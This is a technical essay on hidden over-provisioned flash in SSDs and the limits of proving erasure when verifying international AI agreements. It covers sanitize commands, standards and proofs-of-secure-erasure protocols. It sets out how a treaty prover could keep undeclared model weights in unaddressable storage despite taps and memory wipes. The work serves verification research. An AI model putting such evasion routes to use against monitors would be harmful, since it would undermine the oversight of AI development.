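# Hidden flash storage and the limits of provable erasure in AI clusters

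## Why flash drives hold storage that the host cannot reach

Several proposals for verifying international AI agreements depend on an inspector being able to establish that an AI cluster's memory holds no earlier data. Every flash drive in such a cluster has some storage that the attached computer cannot address, so a check of every address misses that storage.

A solid-state drive (SSD) stores data in flash memory chips, which keep their contents when the power is off. The host, which is the computer using the drive, reads and writes data through numbered addresses. A processor inside the drive, called the controller, chooses where in the chips to store the data for each address. When the host writes new data to an address already in use, the controller puts it in a different place, and the old data remains in the chips for a time. On a magnetic hard disk, an address normally refers to a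 fixed place, so writing new data there destroys the old data.

### Why flash cannot overwrite in place

Flash chips consist of blocks, and each block consists of pages. A drive writes data in pages, and writing can only change 1s to 0s. Changing 0s back to 1s requires erasing a whole block. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) describes drives whose blocks typically held between 64 and 256 pages. To replace one page in place, a drive would have to erase the entire block and write all the other pages back. Erasing also wears out the chips, and flash survives only a limited number of write-and-erase cycles, as *Endurance of NVMe®, SAS, and SATA SSDs*, a Storage Networking Industry Association white paper, explains (Hands, 2021).

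The controller runs software called the flash translation layer, which keeps a map from the host's addresses to physical pages. When the host writes to an address, the controller puts the data in a fresh page and updates the map. To avoid running out of fresh pages, the controller performs garbage collection. It picks a block with many out-of-date pages, copies the current pages to another block, and erases the first. The controller also performs wear levelling, which Samsung describes in a white paper on its data-centre drives as swapping heavily used blocks with free ones so that all the cells age at a similar rate.

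For example, a host might write version A of a sector, the smallest unit it can write, to address 1,000, and the controller might store it in block 12. During garbage collection, the controller later copies A to block 31, and the original stays in block 12 until the controller erases that block. The host then overwrites address 1,000 with version B, which the controller stores in block 40, and the controller updates its map to point there. Reading address 1,000 now returns B. No address leads to A, but A remains in block 31, and perhaps in block 12, until the controller erases those blocks. The controller's software, not the host, determines when that happens.

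Remnant data is old data that remains in the chips after the host has overwritten or deleted it. Wei and colleagues created 1,000 small files on a drive, took the drive apart and searched the chips, where they found up to 16 stale copies of some files. Deleting a file does not immediately erase its data. The host can send a command called TRIM, which marks addresses as no longer in use so that the controller can reclaim the space. But Hands notes that most common Linux file systems send TRIM on a daily or weekly schedule, and the data is still not erased until garbage collection runs.

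Hands also gives a measure of all this copying, the write amplification factor:

write amplification = data written to the flash chips ÷ data written by the host

The factor is close to 1 when the host writes long runs of data in order. Hands estimates about 5 for a data-centre drive of ordinary endurance, which means that roughly four of every five bytes written to the chips are written by the controller for its own purposes, mostly as copies of data already on the drive. Spare flash lowers the factor because the controller can leave a block alone until most of its pages are out of date, so it has less to copy. This is the main reason manufacturers install more flash than a drive's advertised capacity.

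### The kinds of unaddressable capacity

Unaddressable capacity is physical storage that no host address points to. Most of it is over-provisioning, the extra flash beyond a drive's advertised size. Hands describes it as capacity "not accessible to the host", which the controller uses for garbage collection, wear levelling and other background work, and Kingston's *Understanding SSD Over-provisioning (OP)* calls it "invisible to the host operating system". Blocks move in and out of this spare pool all the time, so a block that held an address's current data yesterday can be in the pool today with that data still in it.

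Manufacturers also keep some blocks in reserve. When a block wears out or proves defective, the controller retires it and uses a reserve block instead. The retired block stays in the chip for the rest of the drive's life, possibly with the last data it held. Hard disks have a smaller version of this problem. Wei and colleagues point out that overwriting a disk may miss retired bad blocks.

Many drives also use part of their flash as a cache for bursts of writing, running it in a faster mode that stores one bit in each cell instead of several. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post on experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design, puts this cache at around 30 GB in most 1 TB drives. Hands associates such caches with consumer drives, since data-centre models are designed for steady speed, so the figure may not apply to AI servers. A cache is a borderline case of storage that the host cannot reach,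 because the host can read cached data through ordinary addresses but cannot control whether a piece of data sits in the cache, in the main area, or temporarily in both.

Finally, the controller uses some of the flash itself. Its software and the address map have to survive a power cut, and an encrypting drive has to store its key. None of this space counts towards the advertised capacity.

Samsung and Hands both say that a drive's owner can also enlarge the spare area, which the host cannot address, by giving up usable capacity to make the drive faster or longer-lived. A verifier who knows only the drive's model therefore does not know how its owner has divided it.

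### How much there is

Manufacturers usually express over-provisioning as a share of the capacity that the user sees:

over-provisioning = (physical capacity − user capacity) ÷ user capacity

The drives that Wei and colleagues tested had 6 to 25% more flash than advertised. Manufacturers give similar figures. Samsung's *Over-provisioning* (2014) lists 6.7% for one line of data-centre drives and 28% for another. In Kingston's table, most drives for read-heavy work have 7%, one has 14%, and drives for heavier writing have 28%. With 256 GB of flash, 7% gives a 240 GB drive and 28% gives a 200 GB drive.

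For current data-centre drives the raw amount of flash is harder to find, but the product ranges allow an estimate. Micron (2025) offers its 9550 drive in a PRO version, rated for writing the full capacity once a day, and a MAX version, rated for three times a day. At every size the PRO capacity is 1.2 times the MAX capacity. Solidigm, another manufacturer, sells its D7-P5500 and D7-P5600 drives in pairs with the same ratio, and Kingston's 240 GB and 200 GB drives differ by it too. The likely explanation is that both versions carry the same chips and the high-endurance version reserves more of them. If so, Kingston's percentages imply these sizes for the Micron drives:

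| PRO, advertised | MAX, advertised | Implied flash in both | Unaddressable in PRO | Unaddressable in MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.84 TB | 3.2 TB | 4.1 TB | 0.26 TB | 0.90 TB |
| 7.68 TB | 6.4 TB | 8.2 TB | 0.51 TB | 1.8 TB |
| 15.36 TB | 12.8 TB | 16.4 TB | 1.0 TB | 3.6 TB |
| 30.72 TB | 25.6 TB | 32.8 TB | 2.0 TB | 7.2 TB |

These estimates may well be too low, because memory sizes use a binary gigabyte of 1,073,741,824 bytes, while advertised drive sizes use a gigabyte of one billion bytes. Seagate's *SSD Over-Provisioning And Its Benefits* puts the difference at 7.37%, and a drive has that much spare flash before its manufacturer reserves any more. If the flash in the largest Micron drives comes in binary units, the PRO version has about 4.5 TB beyond its advertised size and the MAX version about 9.6 TB. Public documents therefore leave the PRO drive's hidden capacity uncertain by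 a factor of two.

According to Solidigm's (2025) monitoring guide for its data-centre drives, the host can read an "available spare" value in the drive's health data, which is the percentage of spare capacity remaining. In the guide's sample output, a 7.68 TB drive still shows 100% after the host has written 1.26 million gigabytes to it. An operator can tell from this that the reserve is intact, but not how many bytes it contains. Solidigm gives the full product specification only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

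Hidden flash is unlikely to disappear from mainstream drives, because it lets them endure more writing. Micron rates its 25.6 TB MAX drive for 2.5 times as much random writing over its life as the 30.72 TB PRO drive, in exchange for a sixth less advertised capacity. As drives grow, even a modest percentage of hidden flash becomes a large amount of storage. Toledo (2025), in *Micron G9 NAND-based SSDs set the pace for AI and cloud*, announced a 122 TB data-centre drive and plans for one of 245 TB. With 7% hidden flash, the 122 TB model would have more than 8 TB that its host cannot address.

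### Why a verifier wants an empty memory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes two roles in checking whether AI training follows agreed rules. The prover runs the machines and claims to be following the rules, and the verifier checks the claim. The two could be a company and its regulator, or two rival states.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into two tasks: confirming that the declared uses of large-scale computing power comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires proving a negative, and part of it is accounting for everything that known data centres do.

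*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one approach, compute accounting, in which a data-centre operator shows that its declared and checked work used so much of the chips' total capacity that too little was left for a violation. This accounting is imprecise because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A run that the operator declares at 10^25 operations may really have taken 1.5 × 10^25, and a verifier who has to allow for a gap that large cannot rule out many violations.

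Another approach is to monitor the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps on all the wires that carry information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint to check it. This is meant to make it infeasible for the results of undisclosed work to leave through those wires unnoticed. But a tap registers only data that moves. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes flow, which taps capture, from state, which memory checks probe.

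In a memory wipe, the prover overwrites any stored state by filling all the memory of a server or cluster with data set by the verifier. The prover then answers questions to show that the data is there, a procedure known as a proof of secure erasure. If the memory is full, it cannot hold anything else. According to samdorey, wipes help verify the "completeness" of declared workloads when a verifier combines them with taps, recomputation and protection against side channels (unintended signals, such as radio emissions, that could carry data past the taps).

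An undeclared training run could use the gaps between declared jobs. Training on the scale that concerns Baker and colleagues occupies thousands of AI chips for months, so the half-trained model must be stored between sessions. If the verifier has the cluster wiped during that time, the operator must start the run again or bring the model back in from outside, past the taps. A wipe also gives the verifier a known starting point, so recomputing the declared work from the recorded inputs should reproduce whatever the cluster later sends out. Both arguments assume that the wipe reached everything. One missed terabyte can hold the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each.

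Filling memory may also leave the prover no room to compute. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* sketches a protocol in which random data occupies 99% of a machine's memory throughout the audit period, so any other computation has to fit in roughly the remaining 1%. This approach depends heavily on knowing the true size of the memory. The source is an informal research note, and its author thinks it is fairly likely to contain major errors.

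samdorey's list of the places an AI server has memory includes the registers and caches inside the processors, the high-bandwidth memory next to the graphics chips, the host's RAM and the SSDs, and adds that network switches have memory too. Processor memory and RAM lose their contents without power, while SSDs are designed to retain data. The SSDs also tend to have the most capacity. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* uses round figures of 100 GB of memory on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 1,000 GB of disk. For a system built on Nvidia's later GB200, samdorey assumes 15 TB of storage. At Kingston's percentages, drives totaling 15 TB would contain a further 1 to 4 TB that the host cannot address.

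### The honest owner and the suspected owner

Methods for clearing drives are much older than these proposals and serve a different purpose. Sanitization means making the data on a storage device infeasible to recover with a given level of effort. It is normally done for an owner who wants the data gone, such as a hospital disposing of old computers, and it protects against whoever gets the drive next. Wei and colleagues therefore tie the right level of sanitization to the sensitivity of the data and the skill of the expected adversary. Logical sanitization makes data unrecoverable through the drive's standard commands. Digital sanitization makes it unrecoverable by any digital means, including undocumented commands and tampering with the controller. Overwriting data on a flash drive achieves only logical sanitization.

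When an honest owner fails to sanitize a drive, the failure is accidental. The owner may have relied on a technique designed for hard disks, or the manufacturer may have implemented the erase command incorrectly, as was the case for some drives tested in a laboratory in 2011.

Under a treaty, the owner is the party under suspicion. Cankaya defines the prover as the party that owns and operates the hardware, and assumes that in the worst case a government colludes with all its domestic companies. The owner may want the data to survive. It has held the drives since long before the inspection, and it may control the software in their controllers. If a drive reports a successful erase, the verifier has little more than the prover's word for it. Destroying an encryption key can work well for the hospital, but it proves little when the owner may have kept a copy. A drive's controller is an information-processing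 chip, and Cankaya treats all such chips as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on them had them made and assembled domestically.

The verifier's task is easier than the hospital's in two ways. First, Shavit and Cankaya both assume a "covert adversary", who breaks the rules only while still able to appear compliant. Such a prover holds back when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain, so the verifier does not need certainty. Second, the verifier can tolerate some leftover data. A single surviving page with a patient's name on it is a failure for the hospital, whereas Cankaya asks only that evasion be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. Nobody has yet established whether evasion using hidden flash would meet that standard, and Cankaya lists the evasion that non-erasable flash capacity might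 permit among the open research questions.

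## The case for the drive's own erase commands

Standards bodies and drive makers deal with hidden flash by having the drive's controller erase it. Only the controller tracks where all the data is, and it can reach every block that still works. So the host sends one command, and the controller erases the drive.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a July draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that users cannot feasibly remove all earlier data from a drive with spare flash by overwriting it. It describes dedicated sanitize commands as a more effective way to address all storage areas, but one that requires trusting the manufacturer to have implemented them as expected.

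The commands are also quick and leave the drive usable. A block erase, one of the methods described below, takes seconds to minutes according to the Storage Networking Industry Association (SNIA). Both qualities would appeal to a verifier who wants an AI cluster wiped repeatedly, since destroying thousands of drives each time would be very expensive.

### What each command covers

Most drives accept one of three command sets. ATA is for drives with SATA connections, and SCSI is mainly for drives with SAS connections. NVMe is the usual command set for newer data-centre SSDs, including the Micron and Solidigm drives described earlier. An NVMe drive can have several namespaces, which are portions of its storage that the host can use as separate volumes.

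| Command | User data covered | Coverage beyond the host's addresses | What the drive reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATA Security Erase, normal | All user-accessible addresses | None required | Success or an error |
| ATA Security Erase, enhanced | All user-accessible addresses | Sectors retired after faults | Success or an error |
| ATA and SCSI Sanitize | Whole drive | Retired, spare and over-provisioned blocks, and caches | Progress, then success or failure |
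| NVMe Format | One namespace or all of them | Varies by drive | Completion or an error |
| NVMe Sanitize | Whole drive | Retired, spare and over-provisioned blocks, caches and buffers | Progress, the last result, and whether anything has been written since |

ATA Security Erase comes from the era of hard disks. In normal mode, the drive writes zeros to every user-accessible address. In enhanced mode, it writes a pattern chosen by the manufacturer and also overwrites sectors it has taken out of use. Neither mode was designed around a large, constantly changing pool of spare flash. Dell's disk-wiping tool uses Enhanced Security Erase for ATA hard disks and Sanitize for ATA SSDs, according to a table that BugZero reproduces from Dell's support pages.

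The Sanitize commands are newer and broader. According to *Sanitize Feature*, in the documentation for Seagate's openSeaChest drive utilities, the ATA, SCSI and NVMe versions cover bad, spare and over-provisioned blocks.

NVMe Format mainly changes settings such as the sector size, but the host can request an erase at the same time. According to a comment in Microsoft's firmware source code, the command may destroy the data in all namespaces or only in the one the host specifies, depending on the drive. NVMe Sanitize always applies to the whole drive. According to Suhler's SNIA talk *Storage Sanitization* (2023), this includes the caches and the controller memory buffer, which is memory on the drive that the host can use directly. A sanitize also continues after a restart, according to the technical notes *NVMe Sanitize* (2018). Support for the command is optional, however, so a verifier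 cannot assume that every NVMe drive has it.

After an NVMe sanitize, the host can read a status log. ManKier's *nvme-sanitize-log*, a Linux manual page, lists the possible results: never sanitized, succeeded, in progress or failed. A separate flag shows whether anything has written to the drive since the last successful sanitize. This could help a verifier who arrives some time after a wipe check whether the drive has stayed empty. The host can also run the sanitize in restricted mode, which blocks normal use of the drive after a failure until another sanitize succeeds.

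Even the broadest of these commands applies to user data, not every cell of flash. The controller's software has to remain, or the drive would stop working. Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample manufacturer's statement for an imaginary drive that keeps its device logs after an erase, and they advise buyers to ask which areas a sanitize command does not address. Worn-out blocks are another exception. Suhler (2018) explained in a conference talk that when bad blocks cannot be sanitized, the drive removes them from the pool available for new data. So if a manual describes a command as covering bad blocks, this may only mean that the controller tries to erase them.

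### How a drive carries out a sanitize

The host can usually choose between block erase, overwrite and cryptographic erase, though a given drive may not support all of them.

In a block erase, the controller runs the flash chips' own erase operation on the blocks that hold or have held user data, including those in the spare pool. Garbage collection uses the same operation, but a block erase does not copy any data elsewhere first.

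In an overwrite, the controller writes a pattern across the storage. The host can specify a 32-bit pattern and up to 16 passes, according to Arch Linux's manual page for *nvme-sanitize*, a Linux tool that sends the NVMe command. Unlike a host filling the drive with zeros, a sanitize overwrite bypasses the address map. Overwriting suits magnetic disks better than flash, because every pass wears the flash. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the old practice of making many passes, because it adds very little protection.

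Cryptographic erase leaves the stored data in place and destroys the key needed to read it. It works on self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything they store and do not let the user turn encryption off. When the host writes data P, the drive stores C = E(K, P), where E is the encryption algorithm and K is the media encryption key. To erase the drive, the controller destroys K and generates a new key, K′. The ciphertext C is still in the flash, but decrypting it with K′ produces noise.

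Cryptographic erase suits hidden flash particularly well because the controller does not need to find the old data. If the drive encrypted everything before writing it to the chips, destroying every copy of the key K makes stale copies, cached copies and the contents of retired blocks unreadable. This typically takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the drive. It is the default way to sanitize an NVMe drive in Windows, according to Microsoft's *STORAGE_SANITIZE_METHOD enumeration (ntddstor.h)*.

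The protection is only as good as the weaker of the key and the algorithm:

effort to recover the data = min(strength of the key, strength of the algorithm)

A properly random 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, far too many to try. But if a faulty random number generator can produce only 2^40 different keys, an attacker who knows about the fault has about 1.1 trillion to try, which is feasible on ordinary computers. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore tell buyers to ask how the drive generates its keys and who has validated the method.

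They also set conditions for relying on cryptographic erase. The drive must have encrypted all the data before storing it, so the method is unsuitable if someone turned on encryption after the drive already held sensitive data. Every copy of the key must be destroyed, including any backup outside the drive. Many drives also encrypt the media key with a key encryption key, and may destroy only the key encryption key. An encrypted copy of the media key then remains on the drive, and the data is only as safe as the encryption protecting that copy.

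A key stored in flash can leave stale copies behind, like any other data there. Chandramouli and Hibbard want manufacturers to explain how a drive sanitizes earlier copies of its key, and what it does if the location holding the key is defective. In their sample statement, the hypothetical drive tries to rewrite the defective location, continues, and reports success if the rest of the operation worked. A buyer reading this would know that a report of success does not quite rule out a surviving key.

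Block erase and cryptographic erase can be combined. This is useful for a treaty because a prover who has secretly kept a copy of the key can still read the ciphertext after a cryptographic erase, but not after a successful block erase.

### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST's guidelines, known as SP 800-88, sort sanitization into methods called clear, purge and destroy. NIST finished Revision 2 in September 2025, the first revision since 2014. The July draft defines the methods as follows:

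- Clear covers all the storage that the user can address, and protects against simple attempts to recover data through the drive's normal interface.
- Purge makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but leaves the drive potentially reusable.
- Destroy gives the same protection as purge and leaves the drive unable to store data.

Only purge and destroy are of much use to a verifier worried about hidden flash, since clear by definition covers only the addresses the host can reach. Overwriting a drive from the host is a form of clear. SNIA's table also classes NVMe Format as clear, and lists block erase, cryptographic erase and overwrite under purge. A command's name doesn't reliably show which category it falls into. In Dell's table, Sanitize achieves a purge on NVMe and ATA SSDs, but Erase and Sanitize together achieve only a clear on eMMC, a type of flash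 storage soldered into small devices.

NIST no longer specifies the techniques for each kind of drive. Its announcement of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) recommends that organizations follow IEEE 2883, National Security Agency (NSA) specifications, or another standard they have approved. NIST still gives its own guidance on cryptographic erase.

The engineering association IEEE supplies the technical detail in its standard IEEE 2883-2022, which uses nearly the same categories, with "destruct" in place of "destroy". Hatfield (2022), in *IEEE 2883 Standard*, an overview by its editor, explains that the standard specifies techniques for each type of storage medium and each interface, and sets requirements that a product must meet to conform. The working group thought some earlier standards lacked such requirements. Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*,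 gives the reasoning: "Claims of compliance are meaningless if there are no 'shall' requirements." Suhler's definition of purge requires that nobody can recover user data, even by taking the drive apart and reading the media at a low level.

A host can now ask an NVMe drive for a purge as IEEE 2883 defines it, using the "Purge Required" option described in the Arch Linux manual. On a drive that supports this option, the sanitize command must fail if it does not purge the user data. This removes some ambiguity about what the manufacturer is promising, although the controller still determines whether the erase qualified.

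IEEE 2883.1-2025, a 29-page companion published in June 2025, recommends how to use these methods before an owner reuses, resells or disposes of storage. It introduces no new sanitization methods, according to BitRaser's *IEEE 2883.1-2025 Recommended Practice*, a summary by a company that sells erasure software.

### Checking that the command ran and checking the result

In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the sanitization technique finished successfully. For a sanitize command, an operator can do this by looking at the completion status, any errors and the drive's health. Validation means deciding whether the data is actually gone. An operator might reject an error-free sanitization because the method was wrong for the drive, or because part of the drive had become inaccessible. In one of their examples,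 someone clears an over-provisioned drive with ordinary writes. Every write succeeds, but a substantial amount of user data may remain.

Validation in this sense is a judgement about risk and does not require anyone to inspect the flash. Under the draft, reading back the drive's contents, in full or by sampling, is unnecessary after a clear or purge unless the organization explicitly requires it. That is a reasonable way to save effort for an agency retiring thousands of ordinary drives, but a treaty verifier would probably want more evidence.

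Suhler notes that IEEE 2883 defines ways to check the outcome, by a full read or by sampling. Vendors disagree about how binding these checks are. Jetico's *IEEE 2883-2022 Standard for Sanitizing Storage Explained* gives the checks as a sample of at least 5% of the addressable space after a clear and a full read after a purge, while BitRaser's *IEEE 2883 Standard for Sanitizing Storage* says the standard doesn't require verification. Both could be right if the standard describes how to check but lets the user decide whether to.

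Sampling works well on the part of the drive it can reach. If k leftover sectors are scattered at random and the host reads 5% of all addresses, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.95^k, which is 95% for one sector and 0.6% for 100. But even reading every address would miss data in a block that no address points to.

### Reading the media after a sanitize

Until recently, reading a drive after a sanitize often revealed little, even about the addressable part. When a controller finishes a sanitize, it normally deallocates all addresses, or marks them as unused. If the host then reads one, the controller can return a fixed pattern, such as zeros, without reading the flash at all. Suhler warned in 2023 that some drives return made-up data in this way. Zeros from such a drive show only that the address map is empty, and the old data could still be in the chips.

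NVMe later gained an option to skip deallocation, so that reads would go to the flash. But drives store checksums and error-correcting codes with their data, and after a block erase or cryptographic erase, these may no longer match the flash's contents. The controller then treats the data as corrupt and returns an error.

NVM Express, the group that maintains the NVMe specification, addressed this in Revision 2.1 of August 2024. NVM Express (2024) describes an optional Media Verification state, which works like this:

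1. The host sends a Sanitize command and asks the drive to enter the state afterwards.
2. The controller carries out the erase. If it succeeds, the drive enters the state instead of returning to normal use.
3. The host reads any addresses it likes, and the controller returns what is on the media even where the checksums no longer match.
4. The host sends another command to leave the state. The controller deallocates all user data and the drive returns to normal.

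This allows a host to catch several kinds of unintentional failure. If a block erase skipped part of the addressable space, old data could show up there. If a cryptographic erase failed to change the key, the host would still be able to read its old files. The test is less informative when a cryptographic erase works, because the host reads noise, as it should, but cannot tell from it whether a copy of the old key exists somewhere else. The specification also allows repeated reads of the same address to return different data, to avoid revealing characteristics of the flash, so a verifier cannot expect two reads to match.

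The host still cannot verify that the controller is returning what it found on the media, because every byte comes through the controller. It also cannot verify that the controller erased the storage that has no addresses. On the estimates given earlier, a 7.68 TB drive contains about 8.2 TB of flash, so reading every address would examine at most about 94% of it. Geldman and Hatfield, engineers at the drive makers Kioxia and Seagate, write in an article for NVM Express that the lack of observability makes it difficult to ensure that a sanitize has affected all the storage in a device, and that an audit can cover only the accessible part.

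### A correct and honest controller

The case for erase commands therefore depends on the controller doing what it reports. For ordinary owners this is usually a fair assumption, because the manufacturer has no interest in keeping a hospital's records and would lose business if its erase commands were found not to work. Owners can also ask for evidence. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest requesting the results of any validation testing, and US federal agencies that use cryptographic erase must buy encryption modules validated under FIPS 140, a government standard. Even so, Chandramouli and Hibbard concede that users may find it difficult or impossible to know for sure how a drive implements its sanitize commands. Large computer makers also depend on the drive manufacturers. Dell explains that its wiping tool issues the command and the drive's manufacturer implements the wipe.

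In the 2018 talk "Can You Take the Drive at Its Word?", Suhler concluded that a drive's report of a successful erase can usually be trusted. The exception was a drive that someone had compromised. For example, NSA toolkits had included altered firmware that made drives report success without erasing anything. Suhler thought customers would gain little by asking the manufacturer to review its sanitization firmware with them, because this would expose the manufacturer's intellectual property without proving that the code was free of bugs or that nobody had tampered with a particular drive. The remaining suggestions were spot checks and a one-time read of every address, both of which rely on the data the controller returns.

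A verifier has to consider both firmware bugs and tampering. Testing can find some bugs, and laboratories have found drives that reported a successful erase while their data was still intact. Tampering is harder to rule out when the prover owns the drives. If the verifier could establish that every drive runs correct, unmodified firmware, perhaps because the drives were built for outside inspection, a block erase would be stronger evidence of erasure than anything the host could do through ordinary reads and writes.

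## The case for filling all memory and testing it

In a proof of secure erasure, the method behind a memory wipe, a verifier tests whether a device has stored a fill of random data. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that passes must have stored almost all of the fill. The proof therefore does not rely on a drive's report about itself.

Suppose a device has 1,000 bits of memory and its owner secretly uses 10 of them to keep old data. The other 990 bits can take 2^990 values, but the verifier can choose among 2^1000 fills, so the device can store at most one in every 1,024 fills without error. If the owner of a larger device uses one kilobyte (8,192 bits) this way, the fraction is at most one in 2^8192. Better software and faster computers can't raise it, because the limit comes from the amount of memory left.

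A verifier who knows the size of the memory does not have to trust the device. Tampered firmware can falsely report that it sanitized the memory, but it cannot return random data that the device did not keep.

### Sending a full load of random data

The method comes from work on small, cheap devices, such as wireless sensors, that often lack security hardware. Engineers had tried to detect malware on these devices by asking each one for a checksum of its memory, but researchers had broken several of these schemes. For example, an infected device could compress its legitimate software to make room for malware and still compute the right checksum. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) instead proposed erasing all of a device's memory, whether or not it was infected, and then installing fresh software.

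Their basic protocol has three steps:

1. The verifier sends n random bits, where n is the size of the device's writable memory, and the device writes them over whatever was there.
2. The device sends all n bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.
3. If they match, the verifier sends the new software.

This requires no assumption about the device's computing power, but the random data has to travel both ways. The device could avoid the return trip by sending back a short checksum. An ordinary hash, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, would not work because a cheating device could update the hash as the data arrived and throw each piece away.

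Perito and Tsudik therefore use a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a key, and take the key from the last bits of the random data. The device cannot start computing the checksum until the key arrives, so it must store all the earlier data first. They recommend a key of at least 128 bits.

They also suggest checking only a sample. In their example, a sensor has 640 KB of memory in 5,120 blocks, and a cheater has failed to store 51 of them, about 1%. After the fill, the verifier picks 512 blocks at random and asks for a checksum of those. The chance of catching the cheater is

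1 − (1 − 51/5,120)^512 ≈ 99.4%

The paper prints a 99.94% chance of catching the cheater, but its own formula gives about 99.4%. At that rate, the cheater would pass about once in 170 attempts rather than once in 1,700.

The fill can also deliver the device's new software. The verifier can encrypt the software and send the result instead of random data, because the two look alike without the key. Once the device passes the test, the verifier releases the key and the device decrypts the software in place.

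Perito and Tsudik only sketched a proof for the checksum version. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) points out that the sketch does not specify what properties the authentication code must have. Later researchers supplied formal proofs and tried to reduce how much data the verifier must send.

### Computing the fill from a short seed

Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2011), in *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions*, replaced the long random message with functions they designed to have a short description but take the whole memory to compute. The verifier sends a short random input X, the device computes the output Y and sends it back, and the verifier checks Y. If X and Y are 256 bits each, the exchange takes 64 bytes, whatever the size of the memory.

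Kazana's doctoral thesis, *Security against space-restricted physical attacks* (2012), gives the full construction, which uses a graph (a set of nodes connected by arrows). Each node has a label, which is one block of data. The device computes a node's label by applying a hash function h to the labels of the nodes whose arrows lead into that node.

The graph is a pyramid with M nodes in the bottom row, M − 1 in the next, and so on up to a single node at the top. With M = 4, the device computes four bottom labels, a1 to a4, from the verifier's input. It then works upwards, overwriting labels that it no longer needs:

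| Row | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
| 2 | b1 = h(a1, a2) | b2 = h(a2, a3) | b3 = h(a3, a4) | free |
| 3 | c1 = h(b1, b2) | c2 = h(b2, b3) | free | free |
| 4 | d = h(c1, c2) | free | free | free |

The device returns d. An honest device needs M + 1 blocks of memory, including one spare block for the calculation. Kazana proves that a device following the graph needs at least M − 1 blocks.

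The proof uses the routes up the pyramid from the bottom row to the top. No route has a stored label on it at the start, but every route has one at the end because they all finish at d. At some moment, then, every route has a stored label for the first time. This happens when the device stores a bottom label on a route that was otherwise empty. Each of the other M − 1 bottom nodes begins a route that joins this one, and those routes do not overlap before they join it, so the device must be storing at least one label on each.

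Reducing communication this way increases computing time. A pyramid with M nodes at the bottom has M(M + 1)/2 nodes in total, so doubling the memory roughly quadruples the work. A memory of 1 GB divided into 256-bit blocks has about 34 million blocks, and its pyramid takes about 5.6 × 10^14 hashes. At 100 million hashes per second, computing them takes about two months.

In *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure*, Karvelas and Kiayias (2014) reduced the work to slightly more than proportional to the memory's size, while still sending much less data than the memory holds. They describe the resulting security guarantees as slightly more relaxed. Gil-Pons and colleagues call it a major limitation that the graph-based version provably erases only 1/32 of the memory. On a server with 15 TB of storage, that would be under 0.5 TB, which is not enough for a verifier worried about a 1 TB model. The proof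 does not rule out keeping the other 31/32, though this doesn't mean that anyone knows how to do it.

Karvelas and Kiayias also proposed a version based on hash functions that are hard to invert. Its proof assumes that a cheater cannot compute the hash function while answering the verifier's questions, and later researchers said they knew of no way to enforce this.

### Timing the answers

All these protocols fail if the device can get outside help. A device that still held old data in most of its memory could forward the verifier's messages to a larger computer and relay the answers. Perito and Tsudik therefore assume complete radio silence during the test, and suggest that the verifier could jam the device's other communications.

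*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) proves that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because no protocol can guarantee erasure if a helper can be in the same place as the device. But the helper only has to be far enough away, not completely cut off. The paper proposes a protocol that uses distance bounding, in which the verifier measures how long each answer takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so relaying a question to a helper 150 km away and getting the answer back adds at least a millisecond.

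In that protocol, the device stored a large table of states and moved between them as the verifier asked questions. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) points out that a cheating device could work out from earlier questions that some states would never come up again, and delete them to free space. Trujillo-Rasua's proof had missed this because it treated messages as abstract symbols and did not count bits of memory.

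Bursuc and colleagues developed three protocols with proofs that do count them. In the simplest, the verifier again sends enough random data to fill the memory, but divides it into m blocks of w bits each. The verifier then requests one randomly chosen block in each of r rounds. The device passes if every block is correct and arrives within a set time. Looking up a block should be much quicker than consulting a distant helper.

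Security checks for contactless payment cards already use fast questions of this kind. They time the exchange of 32-bit messages to detect whether someone is relaying the signal from a card that isn't near the card reader.

### The chance that a cheater passes

To calculate how often a cheater could pass, Bursuc and colleagues define a security experiment with two attackers. One is the device itself, which can hold only M bits that are useful for answering questions, because the rest of its memory contains data it wants to keep. The other is a distant helper with unlimited memory and computing power. The experiment runs as follows:

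1. The verifier chooses a random fill of mw bits, and the helper sees all of it.
2. Before each round, the helper prepares any M bits it likes and loads them into the device. It knows every question the verifier has asked so far, but not the next one.
3. The verifier asks for a random block, and the device must answer from those M bits alone. The helper is too far away to take part until the round is over.
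4. The cheater wins if all r answers are correct.

This lets the helper compress the fill, combine blocks in complicated ways, or replace the device's contents after every question. Replacing the contents doesn't help, because each question is random and independent of the others. Some choice of M bits gives the best chance of answering the next question, and the cheater may as well use it every time. If the chance of passing one round is p, the chance of passing r rounds is therefore p^r.

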